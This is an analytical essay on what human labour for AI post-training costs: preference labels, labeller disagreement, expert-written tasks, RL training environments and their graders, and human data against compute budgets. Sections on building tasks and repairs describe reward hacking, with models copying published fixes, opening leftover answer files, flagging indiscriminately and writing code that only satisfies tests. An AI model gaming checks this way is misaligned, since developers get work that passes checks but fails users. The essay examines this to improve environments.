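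Pay varies most of all. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal experts made 3,069 judgements of AI-written work in 242 hours, or just under five minutes each. The researchers valued the experts' time at $48,500, or $200 an hour on average, so each judgement was worth about $16 before adding any vendor's share or the cost of discarded judgements.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost per usable label | Cost of 100,000 |
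|---|---|---|
| None | $6.25 | $625,000 |
| One labeller per pair | $3.13 | $313,000 |
| Three labellers per pair | $9.38 | $938,000 |
| 419 seconds per judgement | $8.73 | $873,000 |
| Half of the price reaches labellers | $8.33 | $833,000 |
| Buyer keeps 44% of labels | $11.39 | $1.14 million |
| Pay of $200 an hour | $62.50 | $6.25 million |

Because the inputs multiply, moderate changes in several of them can greatly change the cost of a label. If three labellers each spend 419 seconds on an item at $20 an hour, half of the price reaches them, and 44% of labels are kept, a usable label costs about $32. A high price per label is therefore weak evidence that the work is well paid.

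The formula also helps explain Lambert's lower figure of $1. With one labeller and the other inputs as in the example, $1 pays for 96 seconds at $20 an hour, or five minutes at $6.40 an hour. Nobody can read two long answers carefully in 96 seconds. So presumably the $1 comparisons are short, the labellers are poorly paid, or the buyer accepts nearly every comparison and most of the price reaches the labeller.

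The formula leaves out the buyer's own costs. The buyer's staff write the instructions, keep the model running for the workers and inspect the batches, and much of this work takes about as long for a small order as for a large one. If that fixed work cost $50,000 (another illustrative figure), it would add 50 cents per label to an order of 100,000 labels and $5 per label to an order of 10,000.

### When labellers disagree

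Preferences have no correct answers to check against, so to find bad labels to throw out, buyers usually check whether labelers agree with each other.

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers preferred the same answer only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues found that the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The gap between these rates may come partly from how the companies chose their workers, since Anthropic chose people for how well they wrote and did not screen them for agreement. But the two groups judged different answers, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons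 was unusually hard.

A simple model shows how many mistakes this could mean. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that everybody picks it with the same probability p, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 0.63, p has to be about 0.75, so about one label in four is wrong. Agreement of 73% would mean that about one in six is wrong.

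Random labelling mistakes push the reward model's scores closer together. Suppose that 90% of careful readers would prefer the first of two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two scores should then differ by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, only 70% of them favour the first answer, and the difference shrinks to about 0.85. The better answer still scores higher, but the assistant gains much less reward by producing it, and the developer needs more comparisons to detect the difference. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias such as a shared taste for flattery.

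Labelling mistakes also limit how accurate a reward model can appear to be. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model would match only 75% of them. Bai and colleagues' reward model matched 74% of the labels on answers from their first assistant, but 70% and then 67% on answers from better ones. They took this as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart, much as Meta found with Llama 2.

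### What a second opinion buys

The obvious remedy is to ask more people about each pair. The same simple model, with p at 0.75, gives the following results.

| Method | Judgements per usable label | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 1 | 75% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 85% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 90% |
| Two labellers, keeping only the pairs on which they agree | 3.2 | 90% |

The first two extra opinions add ten points of accuracy and the next two add five. Similarly, when Meta compared finished models, it used three people per pair because using five had made no significant difference in earlier tests. In Hartmann's experiment, where the sentences had correct answers, individual crowdworkers who said they had English-language skills were right 69% of the time, while a majority vote was right 86% of the time. But roughly ten people judged each sentence, so the improvement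 cost about ten times as much.

Keeping only the pairs on which two people agree is as accurate as taking five votes on each pair and costs about two-thirds as much, but it discards 37% of the pairs. In the model, the discarded pairs are a random selection, but in practice many will be close calls, which become more common as the assistant improves.

The same money buys one label on each of three pairs or three labels on one pair. Bai and colleagues chose to label more pairs, while NVIDIA chose to collect more ratings of each answer. For HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each answer, two more rated it if the first three disagreed widely, and only the three closest ratings counted. NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the ratings, so they collected roughly six for every three they kept. At the example's price of $2.50 a judgement, that comes to about $15 per finished item if the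 buyer pays for the rejected work.

Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter base model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 88.8% with the roughly 10,000 pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and 73.9% with Anthropic's much larger set from 2022. Repeat labelling doesn't account for the whole difference, because HelpSteer2 also contained answers from newer models and used detailed ratings instead of simple choices. Even so, the result suggests that a small, carefully checked dataset can be more useful than a large, noisy one.

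NVIDIA has since used the method on a larger scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. Three to five people judged each pair, which makes over 120,000 judgements. Workers at one vendor, Scale AI, tended to call one answer clearly better, while those at the other, Translated, who handled the languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suspect that Scale AI may have trained its workers to take firmer positions, but the Translated workers may also have had easier prompts. If training is the reason, the ratings partly reflect how the vendor trained its workers, not just which answers they preferred.

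### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Although the simple model assumes that one answer really is better, people often disagree about which one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that kept each person's individual judgement, and found real disagreement in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples of the disputed pairs, the most common reason was length. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and people differed over which they wanted. Other prompts were unclear, and the two answers reasonably interpreted them in different ways. Factual errors and other outright faults played a part in only 14% of the disputed pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

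Adding labellers does not resolve differences of taste. If 60% of people like long answers, a majority vote among a hundred labellers discards the preference of the other 40%. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority votes favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when people agreed. Even for pairs that most labellers had called a tie, one such model gave the answer it scored higher a 66% chance of winning. Training on every individual vote made the reward models less confident overall, but they still did not distinguish divided cases from the rest. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer did better, using only the individual votes that the developer had already paid for.

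This makes it harder to say which labels are wasted. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) dropped 10% of their comparisons because the labellers disagreed too much, and another 22% because the average showed no clear winner, which left about 70%. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although removing disagreements is bound to raise the score. The cleaned data is easier to learn from, but if Zhang and colleagues are right, the buyer also paid for and discarded a lot of accurate information about what different people want.

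Asking people for their reasons may be a cheaper way to learn from a disagreement. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, labellers who only chose between two answers took 419 seconds per pair, while those who also marked the passages they liked or disliked, and said why, took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. Most of the time evidently went on reading the answers and choosing between them. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and the researchers trained a small model to prefer the rewritten versions. Judging by its ratings from human evaluators, this model would beat one trained on the choices alone about 73% of the time, though with only 277 annotated answers the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 81%.

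## Why has the work moved to experts and simulated workplaces, and what does that cost?

Workers can usefully compare two answers only if they can tell which is better, and Meta's workers found this harder as Llama 2 improved. With newer models, the people who can tell are often specialists. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes GDPval, an OpenAI test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as filing a tax return for a fictional person. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped write the tasks, and experts then chose between a model's work and a human expert's. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, won or tied 71% of the comparisons. Someone who doesn't know the occupation would probably judge such work mostly on how it looks.

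Developers therefore pay for knowledge that models still lack. Kourabi and Patel describe finance professionals, doctors and lawyers who design tasks, write solutions and decide how to score them, typically on contracts of at least three months. The magazine feature *Feeding the machine* quotes Edwin Chen, whose company Surge sells training data, dismissing other vendors as "body shops" that tried to make up for poor quality with numbers. Chen was talking about competitors, but buyers do seem to have moved towards quality over numbers.

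Developers also want knowledge they can reuse. Comparisons become less useful as the model changes, but a rubric or an automatic test can score any number of attempts, including those by later models, until the task becomes too easy.

However, not all expertise can be written as a list of criteria. Shisa AI's *ai value chain* describes a June 2026 paper in which the hedge fund Bridgewater tested the best available models on document analysis that its investors consider trivial. The models scored around 50%, and stayed under 80% even with prompts written by the fund's experts. Bridgewater said this was because the experts could not fully put their judgement into written instructions. If so, a rubric written by the same experts would presumably leave out some of that judgement too.

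### Building one task

A training environment is a simulated workplace or program in which a model attempts tasks and gets an automatic score. In 2026, Barber and Denain gathered accounts for the research group Epoch AI from 18 people, some at companies that sell environments and others at AI developers. The examples include copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, a program that financial analysts use. The task below is invented, but its steps follow Barber and Denain's account.

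Engineers build a working copy of a spreadsheet program and an email inbox. An accountant then writes the files of a fictional company, including its sales for April to June and a policy that counts each sale on the day the goods ship. The accountant also plants a mistake by listing one large order under 30 June, even though the goods shipped on 3 July and the sale belongs to the next quarter.

The model's task is to report the recorded revenue for each region and write the finance director a short note about any entries that need correcting. The instructions leave out shipping dates because a good accountant would know to check them.

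The grader combines a program, which compares the regional totals with the correct ones, and a language model, which marks the note yes or no on each remaining line of the rubric. Here is how three possible answers would score.

| Criterion | Points | Misses the order | Finds the order | Flags every late-June order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional totals match the sales file | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Note says the 3 July shipment belongs to the next quarter | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
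| Note gives the corrected total for that region | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Note is under 200 words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Note flags an order that is correctly dated | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | 4 | 10 | 3 |

Dividing these totals by the maximum of 10 gives rewards of 0.4, 1 and 0.3. The accountant uses judgement to set the points as well as the criteria. An answer that misses the order still earns 4 points, which may be too many for a note that omits the one thing the director needed to know.

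Next, the builders run a current model on the task many times. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so a second expert tries it without seeing the solution. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

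Hard tasks need many attempts, because the model learns only if at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 2%, this is 28% for 16 attempts, 73% for 64 and 92% for 128.

The trial runs also expose faults in the grader. Suppose the first version of the rubric had no penalty for false alarms. An answer that flagged every late-June order would have scored 7, and an honest answer that missed the mistake would have scored 4, so training would have made indiscriminate flagging more common. With the penalty, the answer that flags everything scores 3, and training makes such flagging less common. But another batch of attempts may reveal another trick, such as opening a file of correct totals that an engineer left in the environment. After each repair, somebody has to run the task again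 and read what the model did.

### Repairs as a labour cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. In programming tasks, a model may search for a published solution or look at later versions of the code that already contain the bug fix. One founder of an environment company said checking for such tricks takes "many many iterations".

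Cheating that succeeds on a hard task can do a lot of damage, because training reinforces rare successes more strongly. By DeepSeek's formula, a single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1.73 for each of four successes among 16. If the single success was a cheat, training pushes the model very strongly towards cheating, and there is no honest success to offset it.

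Some faults are much harder to spot because the model does nothing that looks like cheating. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Niederman, Yang and Erdil discuss tasks that developers extract from public code repositories and grade with the tests that programmers wrote for their own changes. Suppose the task is to add a text box to a form. The original programmer's test may look for the box by an internal name that the instruction never mentions, so a good solution fails unless the model guesses the name. After many such tasks, the model learns to guess what the tests will check and to neglect everything else.

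In their example of the result, a user opens a pop-up window, types some text and drags the mouse to select it. The cursor ends up outside the window, the program treats this as a click elsewhere, and the window closes and loses the text. An ordinary test wouldn't catch this, because it only opens the window, enters text and presses save. According to them, telling the model not to behave in such ways works for a few turns, then the model returns to its earlier behaviour.

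All three work at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, so they have an interest in making cheap ones look harmful. Their account rests largely on experience with models rather than a controlled experiment. Still, the mechanism is ordinary reward hacking, and the interviews suggest that others in the industry worry about it too.

Better tests take more work to design. Mechanize's GBA Eval gives a model 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, an old Nintendo games console. The same game and button presses should always produce the same pictures, so a grader can compare the model's program with a correct one frame by frame. Most of the score depends on how the program handles sequences of button presses during play. Models rarely test their own programs past the opening screens, so they would score much higher if the grader checked only whether games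 started.

To estimate roughly what repairs add, suppose the accountant in the earlier example spends four hours writing the task, a second expert spends two hours solving it, and four rounds of repairs take an hour and a half each. The experts would spend 12 hours in total, half of them on repairs. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $1,200, not including payments to engineers or the vendor.

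Adding people does not easily speed this up. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and checking their work is. Another said their company could earn more if it could produce tasks of the required quality faster.

### What environments and tasks cost

The most often quoted price, from Kourabi and Patel, is about $20,000 for a copied website. They report that environment companies hire overseas developers to imitate sites such as DoorDash, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At that price, a hundred copies cost about $2 million. The other prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews.

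| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Mostly $200–$2,000 |
| One especially complex programming task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A contract | $300,000–$500,000 in some cases, often over $1 million a quarter |

Sellers supplied many of these figures, but a researcher at a newer AI developer confirmed the range for tasks. Two founders agreed that a customer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task, which keeps it from competitors.

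The website itself can cost much less than its tasks. A copied program may support hundreds of tasks, and 300 tasks at $200–$2,000 each cost $60,000 to $600,000, or three to thirty times the price of the $20,000 site. Task costs may also explain some of the highest reported prices. *The data industry is still immature*, a blog post, repeats a report that developers pay over $1 million for a single environment. That is possible if the price includes the tasks, since a $300,000 copy of Slack with 500 tasks at $1,500 each would cost $1.05 million.

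The cheapest tasks leave little money for expertise. *JudgmentBench* valued legal experts' time at $200 an hour, so a $200 task would pay for one hour even if the vendor took no cut. That seems too little to write, solve and repair a difficult legal task. Vendors probably need to use less specialised people for the cheapest tasks, or rely heavily on models.

A task costs far more than one human comparison of two answers, but developers can use it many times. If a developer makes 64 attempts at a $1,000 task in each of five training runs, it gets 320 scored attempts for about $3 each, excluding computing costs. That is within Lambert's price range for a human comparison. However, a comparison also helps a reward model score many later answers, so the two are not quite equivalent.

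### The reported billion dollars

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by the news site The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The report does not show that Anthropic signed contracts for that amount. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model, about a fortieth as many.

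Later estimates are lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), an investment firm's analysis, put Anthropic's spending in the tens of millions of dollars a year and forecast that spending would grow three to five times into 2026. If the starting figure was $50 million, it would grow to $150–250 million. Wing has a reason to make the market look large, because it has invested in a company that builds environments (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026). That incentive would push its estimate up, so I am less inclined to discount a figure so far below $1 billion.

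Two other published totals give no separate figure for environments. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast of $500 million for a year's training data, which may or may not include environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. *The data industry is still immature* mentions that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly spend hundreds of millions a year on environments. None of these figures shows that Anthropic spent the billion.

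### Does a cheap task waste computing?

Mechanize, which sells tasks to developers and would gain if they agreed, has argued that they should pay much more for each one. In August 2025, its founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers would soon spend a few thousand dollars per task on their main models.

Their calculation starts with the length of an attempt. They put the average for advanced tasks at about 100,000 tokens and expected it to reach 500,000 within a year, because Epoch AI had found lengths growing about fivefold annually. They priced those tokens at $15 per million, then the price of output from xAI's Grok 4, on the grounds that a developer could sell the same computing to customers. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs

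500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

If the developer uses the task five times in research and final training runs, the computing costs $2,400 in total. Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to save money by using a $100 task and then spend that much on computing for it.

Erdil and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1 used 64 attempts per question, but DeepSeek's paper describes 16. With 16 attempts, the cost falls to $120 per run, or $600 for five runs. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 and 128 attempts, so 64 is still reasonable for hard tasks.

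The token price is more doubtful because it includes a markup, and Anthropic's stock market filing gives some idea of how large that can be. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, and Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of the computing bill went on serving customers. That is under $3 billion, so revenue was at least about 5.5 times the cost of that computing. If a similar markup applied to the $15, the underlying cost would be at most about $2.75. This is only a rough guide, because the filing covers a different company a year later and its revenue includes more than sales by the token.

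| Cost per million tokens | One run of 64 attempts | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| $15.00 | $480 | $2,400 |
| $5.00 | $160 | $800 |
| $2.75 | $88 | $440 |
| $1.50 | $48 | $240 |

The right row depends partly on whether the developer has spare computing capacity. If customers would buy every token it could produce, training costs it sales, and $15 is a fair price. If some of its chips would otherwise sit idle, the cost of running them is a better estimate.

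According to one reply to Mechanize, the argument points in the right direction but overstates typical spending by perhaps ten times or more. Many tasks are smaller than the ones in the calculation, and an attempt may cost between 10 cents and $1 instead of $7.50. At 100 to 1,000 attempts over a task's life, the computing would cost between $10 and $1,000. The reply also predicts that developers will spend about ten times as much on computing as on environments, because they already know how to buy huge amounts of computing but can't quickly find enough good tasks.

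This second point seems right to me. A developer needn't spend the same amount on good tasks and computing, even if each makes the other more valuable. Spending a tenth as much on tasks as on computing could be the best choice, and the two budgets could still rise together.

A better way to decide is to estimate how much money the extra quality saves. Suppose more careful checking reduces the share of useless tasks from 30% to 10%. With $2,400 of computing per task, this saves an average of $480 per task, so $300 of checking would be worthwhile. With $440 of computing, it saves only $88, so the same checking would not be. This estimate leaves out the bad habits that a faulty task can teach, which could easily matter more than the wasted computing.

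Mechanize's later comments fit the reply better than they fit its own prediction. Niederman and colleagues say that developers buy cheap training tasks in bulk and pay more for each task they use to test models. Erdil, who also co-wrote the 2025 argument, explains that a training run may use a task only a couple of times, while developers repeat their trusted tests on many versions of a model. On that account, higher spending per task makes sense for tests, because each test task uses a lot of computing. The $200–$2,000 that Barber and Denain report for most tasks also falls short of a few thousand dollars, although the top of the range comes fairly close.

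### Which skills developers still buy

Models now do much of the routine work of making programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. The system then ran the tests before and after the real fix, keeping a task only if at least one test failed at first, the fix made every failing test pass, and nothing else broke. After all filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, or just under 5%. Another project, SWE-smith, uses models and simple programs to insert bugs into working code, and keeps the bugs that make an existing test fail.

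These checks confirm that the original solution passes the tests, but not that the tests would reject a poor solution or accept another good one. Other benchmarks have had the same weakness. For SWE-bench Verified, people had to review the tasks by hand to remove unfair tests that automatic filters had missed.

Models are less reliable at building the settings. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many people use AI to produce copies of websites that are too buggy to be useful for training. Models also imitate a program's users poorly. Niederman and colleagues find that simulated users tend to do the same few things, whereas a real user might accidentally paste a whole document into a password box.

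Both people and models write rubrics. Lambert says models write many of them, but Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most, and that a few companies were trying to automate the work. Models can also translate experts' material into other languages, so a developer does not need to hire a separate expert for each language.

Demand for people has moved towards office work, such as filing expenses, updating customer records and preparing slides. Interviewees thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, because the tasks are easy to make and training on them carries over less well to other abilities. Kourabi and Patel also saw more spending on photography, music and design, where a program can't easily check the result.

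In people who write tasks, one founder valued knowledge of the field and skill at prompting above training in machine learning. Others looked for people who know how customers use a product, or who have used the latest models enough to know where they fail. Knowledge of these failures goes out of date quickly, because each new model fails in different places.

Developers also pay for supervision, either through a vendor's margin or by hiring their own staff, as OpenAI and xAI have done. Supervisors have to motivate the contractors and check their solutions. They also have to make sure the contractors haven't had a language model do the work, because the developer would then be paying expert rates for output it could have generated itself.

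## How large is human labour in the whole cost of a model?

Human data probably costs large developers much less than all the computing they do to develop a model, though it can cost more than computing in a small project that starts from an existing model. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang) estimates that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. However, that estimate counts only the computing for each model's final training run, and developers do most of their computing before that run.

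### The estimate for 2024

Developers rarely publish what they pay for human data, so Zhu and Kang added up estimates of 2024 revenue for major data vendors, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They then added up public estimates of the computing cost of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The estimated vendor revenue was about 3.1 times the estimated computing cost.

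The two totals don't cover the same work. Vendors' revenue includes sales to customers other than AI developers. Scale AI, which took in about $870 million that year, also works for governments and carmakers. AI developers used the data they bought on many models, including failed experiments and models they never released. Vendors' revenue includes the data bought for those models, but the computing total leaves out the computing used on them.

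Some omissions work in the other direction. Vendors' revenue doesn't include contractors whom developers hire directly, or the developers' own staff.

Zhu and Kang also report that data-labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the first figure largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. The figure is a poor guide to how fast developers' spending grew, because Mercor seems too small to have had this effect on the total. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $1 million at the end of 2023 and $34.6 million at the end of 2024. The increase is about 4% of Scale AI's 2024 revenue. A company that small can greatly raise the average of several companies' growth rates while adding little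 to their combined revenue.

### Most computing comes before the final run

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates synthetic data, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research computing spending that goes to this work. Their analysis, published by Epoch AI, used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI and the stock market documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

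The Chinese companies disclosed their spending on research computing but not the cost of each model. Denain and Wu therefore worked out the final runs from the number of calculations each one took:

cost = calculations / (peak calculations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

They put utilisation, the fraction of its peak speed that a processor reaches, at 15–35% for pretraining and lower for reinforcement learning. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour. For example, a run of 10^24 calculations on processors with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 calculations per second takes about 1.12 million processor-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs about $2.2 million. They also allowed for the delay between research and release by matching each period's spending with models released a quarter later.

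OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to final training runs. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, cover 12 months across 2024 and 2025. MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because a large part of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving MiniMax's video models out of the final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research that went into them.

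Lambert describes a similar pattern for post-training alone. Developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the last few runs, which would then make up roughly 1–9% of the total computing. The Tülu 3 team ran something like thousands of experiments and evaluations on a small version of the model before it had a final one.

Even the last stage includes a lot of computing that does not contribute to the released model. For the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers tried four learning rates (settings for how far each training step changes the model) to find the best one. Each trial used 256 processors for 36 hours. Together, the trials took about 37,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $74,000 at $2 an hour. The developers then spent about 12 hours evaluating and combining the results. After the first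 release, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price.

The table starts with Zhu and Kang's ratio and changes what goes into each total.

| Human data | Computing | Spending on human data per $1 of computing |
|---|---|---|
| All vendor revenue | Final runs only | $3.10 |
| Half of vendor revenue | Final runs only | $1.55 |
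| All vendor revenue | All research, at MiniMax's share | $0.70 |
| All vendor revenue | All research, at Z.ai's share | $0.38 |
| All vendor revenue | All research, at OpenAI's share | $0.30 |
| Half of vendor revenue | All research, at OpenAI's share | $0.15 |

The figure of one half is only an illustration, since nobody has published how much of the vendors' 2024 revenue came from these developers. OpenAI's estimated share of research computing used for final runs is probably the best match for Zhu and Kang's list, because it covers the same year and a company of the right size. Human data would cost more than computing only if that share were above 32%, and the estimates for all three companies are below that.

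Scale AI's revenue from all its customers in 2024 was about 17% of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing.

Counting only the final run can still be reasonable. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor that learns which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments and reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. For that company, the final run is a more sensible measure of computing, but an estimate that uses it should also leave out the human data that the first developer bought for its experiments.

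### Two cheap training runs

Zhu and Kang's two case studies have even higher ratios. They assume that a person would charge $100 to label each example. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and about $500,000 of computing for its reinforcement learning. The examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing. Its examples would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

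The $100 is an assumed cost for human labels, and neither case study shows that the developer paid it. It is more than Lambert's price for most comparisons and less than the usual price of a task in a training environment, so it isn't absurd for a difficult problem with a checked answer. But developers can often get such problems much more cheaply. DeepSeek, for instance, took programming problems from contest sites and had a model write the tests.

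Zhu and Kang point out that human data would still be the larger cost even if the prices they used were ten times too high. That is true when the comparison includes only the computing for the final run. The next table adds the computing for experiments, using Lambert's range of 10 to 100 times the final run.

| Computing included | MiniMax-M1, $100 labels | MiniMax-M1, $10 labels | SkyRL-SQL, $100 labels | SkyRL-SQL, $10 labels |
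|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 28 | 2.8 | 167 | 17 |
| Final run and experiments at 10 times its cost | 2.5 | 0.25 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Final run and experiments at 100 times its cost | 0.28 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 0.17 |

The numbers are dollars spent on human data per dollar spent on computing. Lambert's range describes the development of a whole post-training recipe, and a narrow project like SkyRL-SQL may need fewer experiments. So it seems quite plausible that data would have cost more than computing for SkyRL-SQL if people had written its examples. For MiniMax-M1, either could be the larger cost. Both calculations leave out the cost of pretraining the model that the developers started from.

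Zhu and Kang go further and predict that high-quality human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continue. This could happen even if human data is a small share of the cost, because any input can delay the work if developers can't get enough of it. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees described this problem with training environments. In an analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could, and that going further would have required either more experiments than it had the computing or time for, or post-training data that it didn't have. The analysis doesn't establish which of these was the limit.

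### Salaries

Vendor revenue also excludes the pay of the employees who design the training. They write the labelling instructions, choose the data, build the tests and decide which version to release.

*The state of post-training in 2025*, a January 2025 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives rough guesses of what Meta spent on post-training. Lambert based them mainly on staff numbers and data costs, then added computing costs.

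| Model | Release | Estimated cost of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Early 2023 | Far below $1 million |
| Llama 2 | Mid-2023 | $10–20 million |
| Llama 3.1 | Mid-2024 | Over $50 million |

The first LLaMA had only supervised fine-tuning, while Llama 2 had 1.4 million human comparisons, RLHF and safety training. At the time, Lambert quoted $5 to $20 per comparison, so Llama 2's comparisons alone would have cost $7 million to $28 million. The top of that range is more than the estimate for the whole project, so Meta presumably paid closer to $5 than to $20 per comparison.

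For Llama 3.1, Lambert assumed a similar amount of preference data but a post-training team of about 200 people. If each person cost Meta $250,000 (an illustrative figure), the team would cost $50 million, excluding data. Meta's own employees may well have cost more than the data workers. Lambert added that the true total could be much higher.

Tülu 3 gives some idea of the costs that remain when a developer buys no human data. This large academic project relied on AI feedback and synthetic data, but it still had to pay for researchers and computing. Lambert, who worked on it, put its cost at over $1 million.

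At the time, Lambert thought post-training was still far cheaper than pretraining, even with people and data included. By Zhu and Kang's calculation, however, human data alone would cost more than the final training run, including pretraining. Lambert's figures are guesses too, though they come from someone who has run such projects. Lambert also expected the balance to change, since post-training could take 40% or more of the computing for reasoning models like OpenAI's o1.

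OpenAI's accounts give a rough upper limit on labour's share of one company's research budget. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. If about $5 billion of that went on computing, roughly $2.8 billion was left for everything else, including researchers' pay and training data. Human labour of every kind could therefore have made up at most about 36% of the budget. The real share was probably lower, and only some of the researchers worked on post-training. The $7.81 billion and $5 billion figures come from different sources, which might define research spending differently.

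OpenAI's research and development spending rose to about $19 billion in 2025, out of total spending of about $34 billion. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) attributes these figures to audited accounts reported by the Financial Times.

PC Gamer reports that OpenAI forecast $500 million for a year's training data and expected that cost to fall. The sum is a small share of the budget whichever recent year it belongs to. It would be 6% of research and development spending in 2024 and under 3% in 2025. For 2026, it would be under 2% of the $32 billion that The Decoder reports OpenAI planned to spend on training models. The forecast probably leaves out the pay of OpenAI's own staff, and may include licences for published text as well as work by data workers.

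### What the vendors earn

Vendors have grown a lot since 2024, so the old ratio may no longer apply. The best recent figures come from Mercor's financial documents. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this, or $559 million, came from companies that build large general-purpose models. Mercor has told potential investors that its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

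This is gross revenue, meaning what customers paid before Mercor paid its contractors. About two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, according to The Information's reporting, which 茄子 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (roughly, "The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly took in 4.16 billion yuan in half a year, more than in all of last year"). The contractors' share would be about $410 million for the half-year. Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

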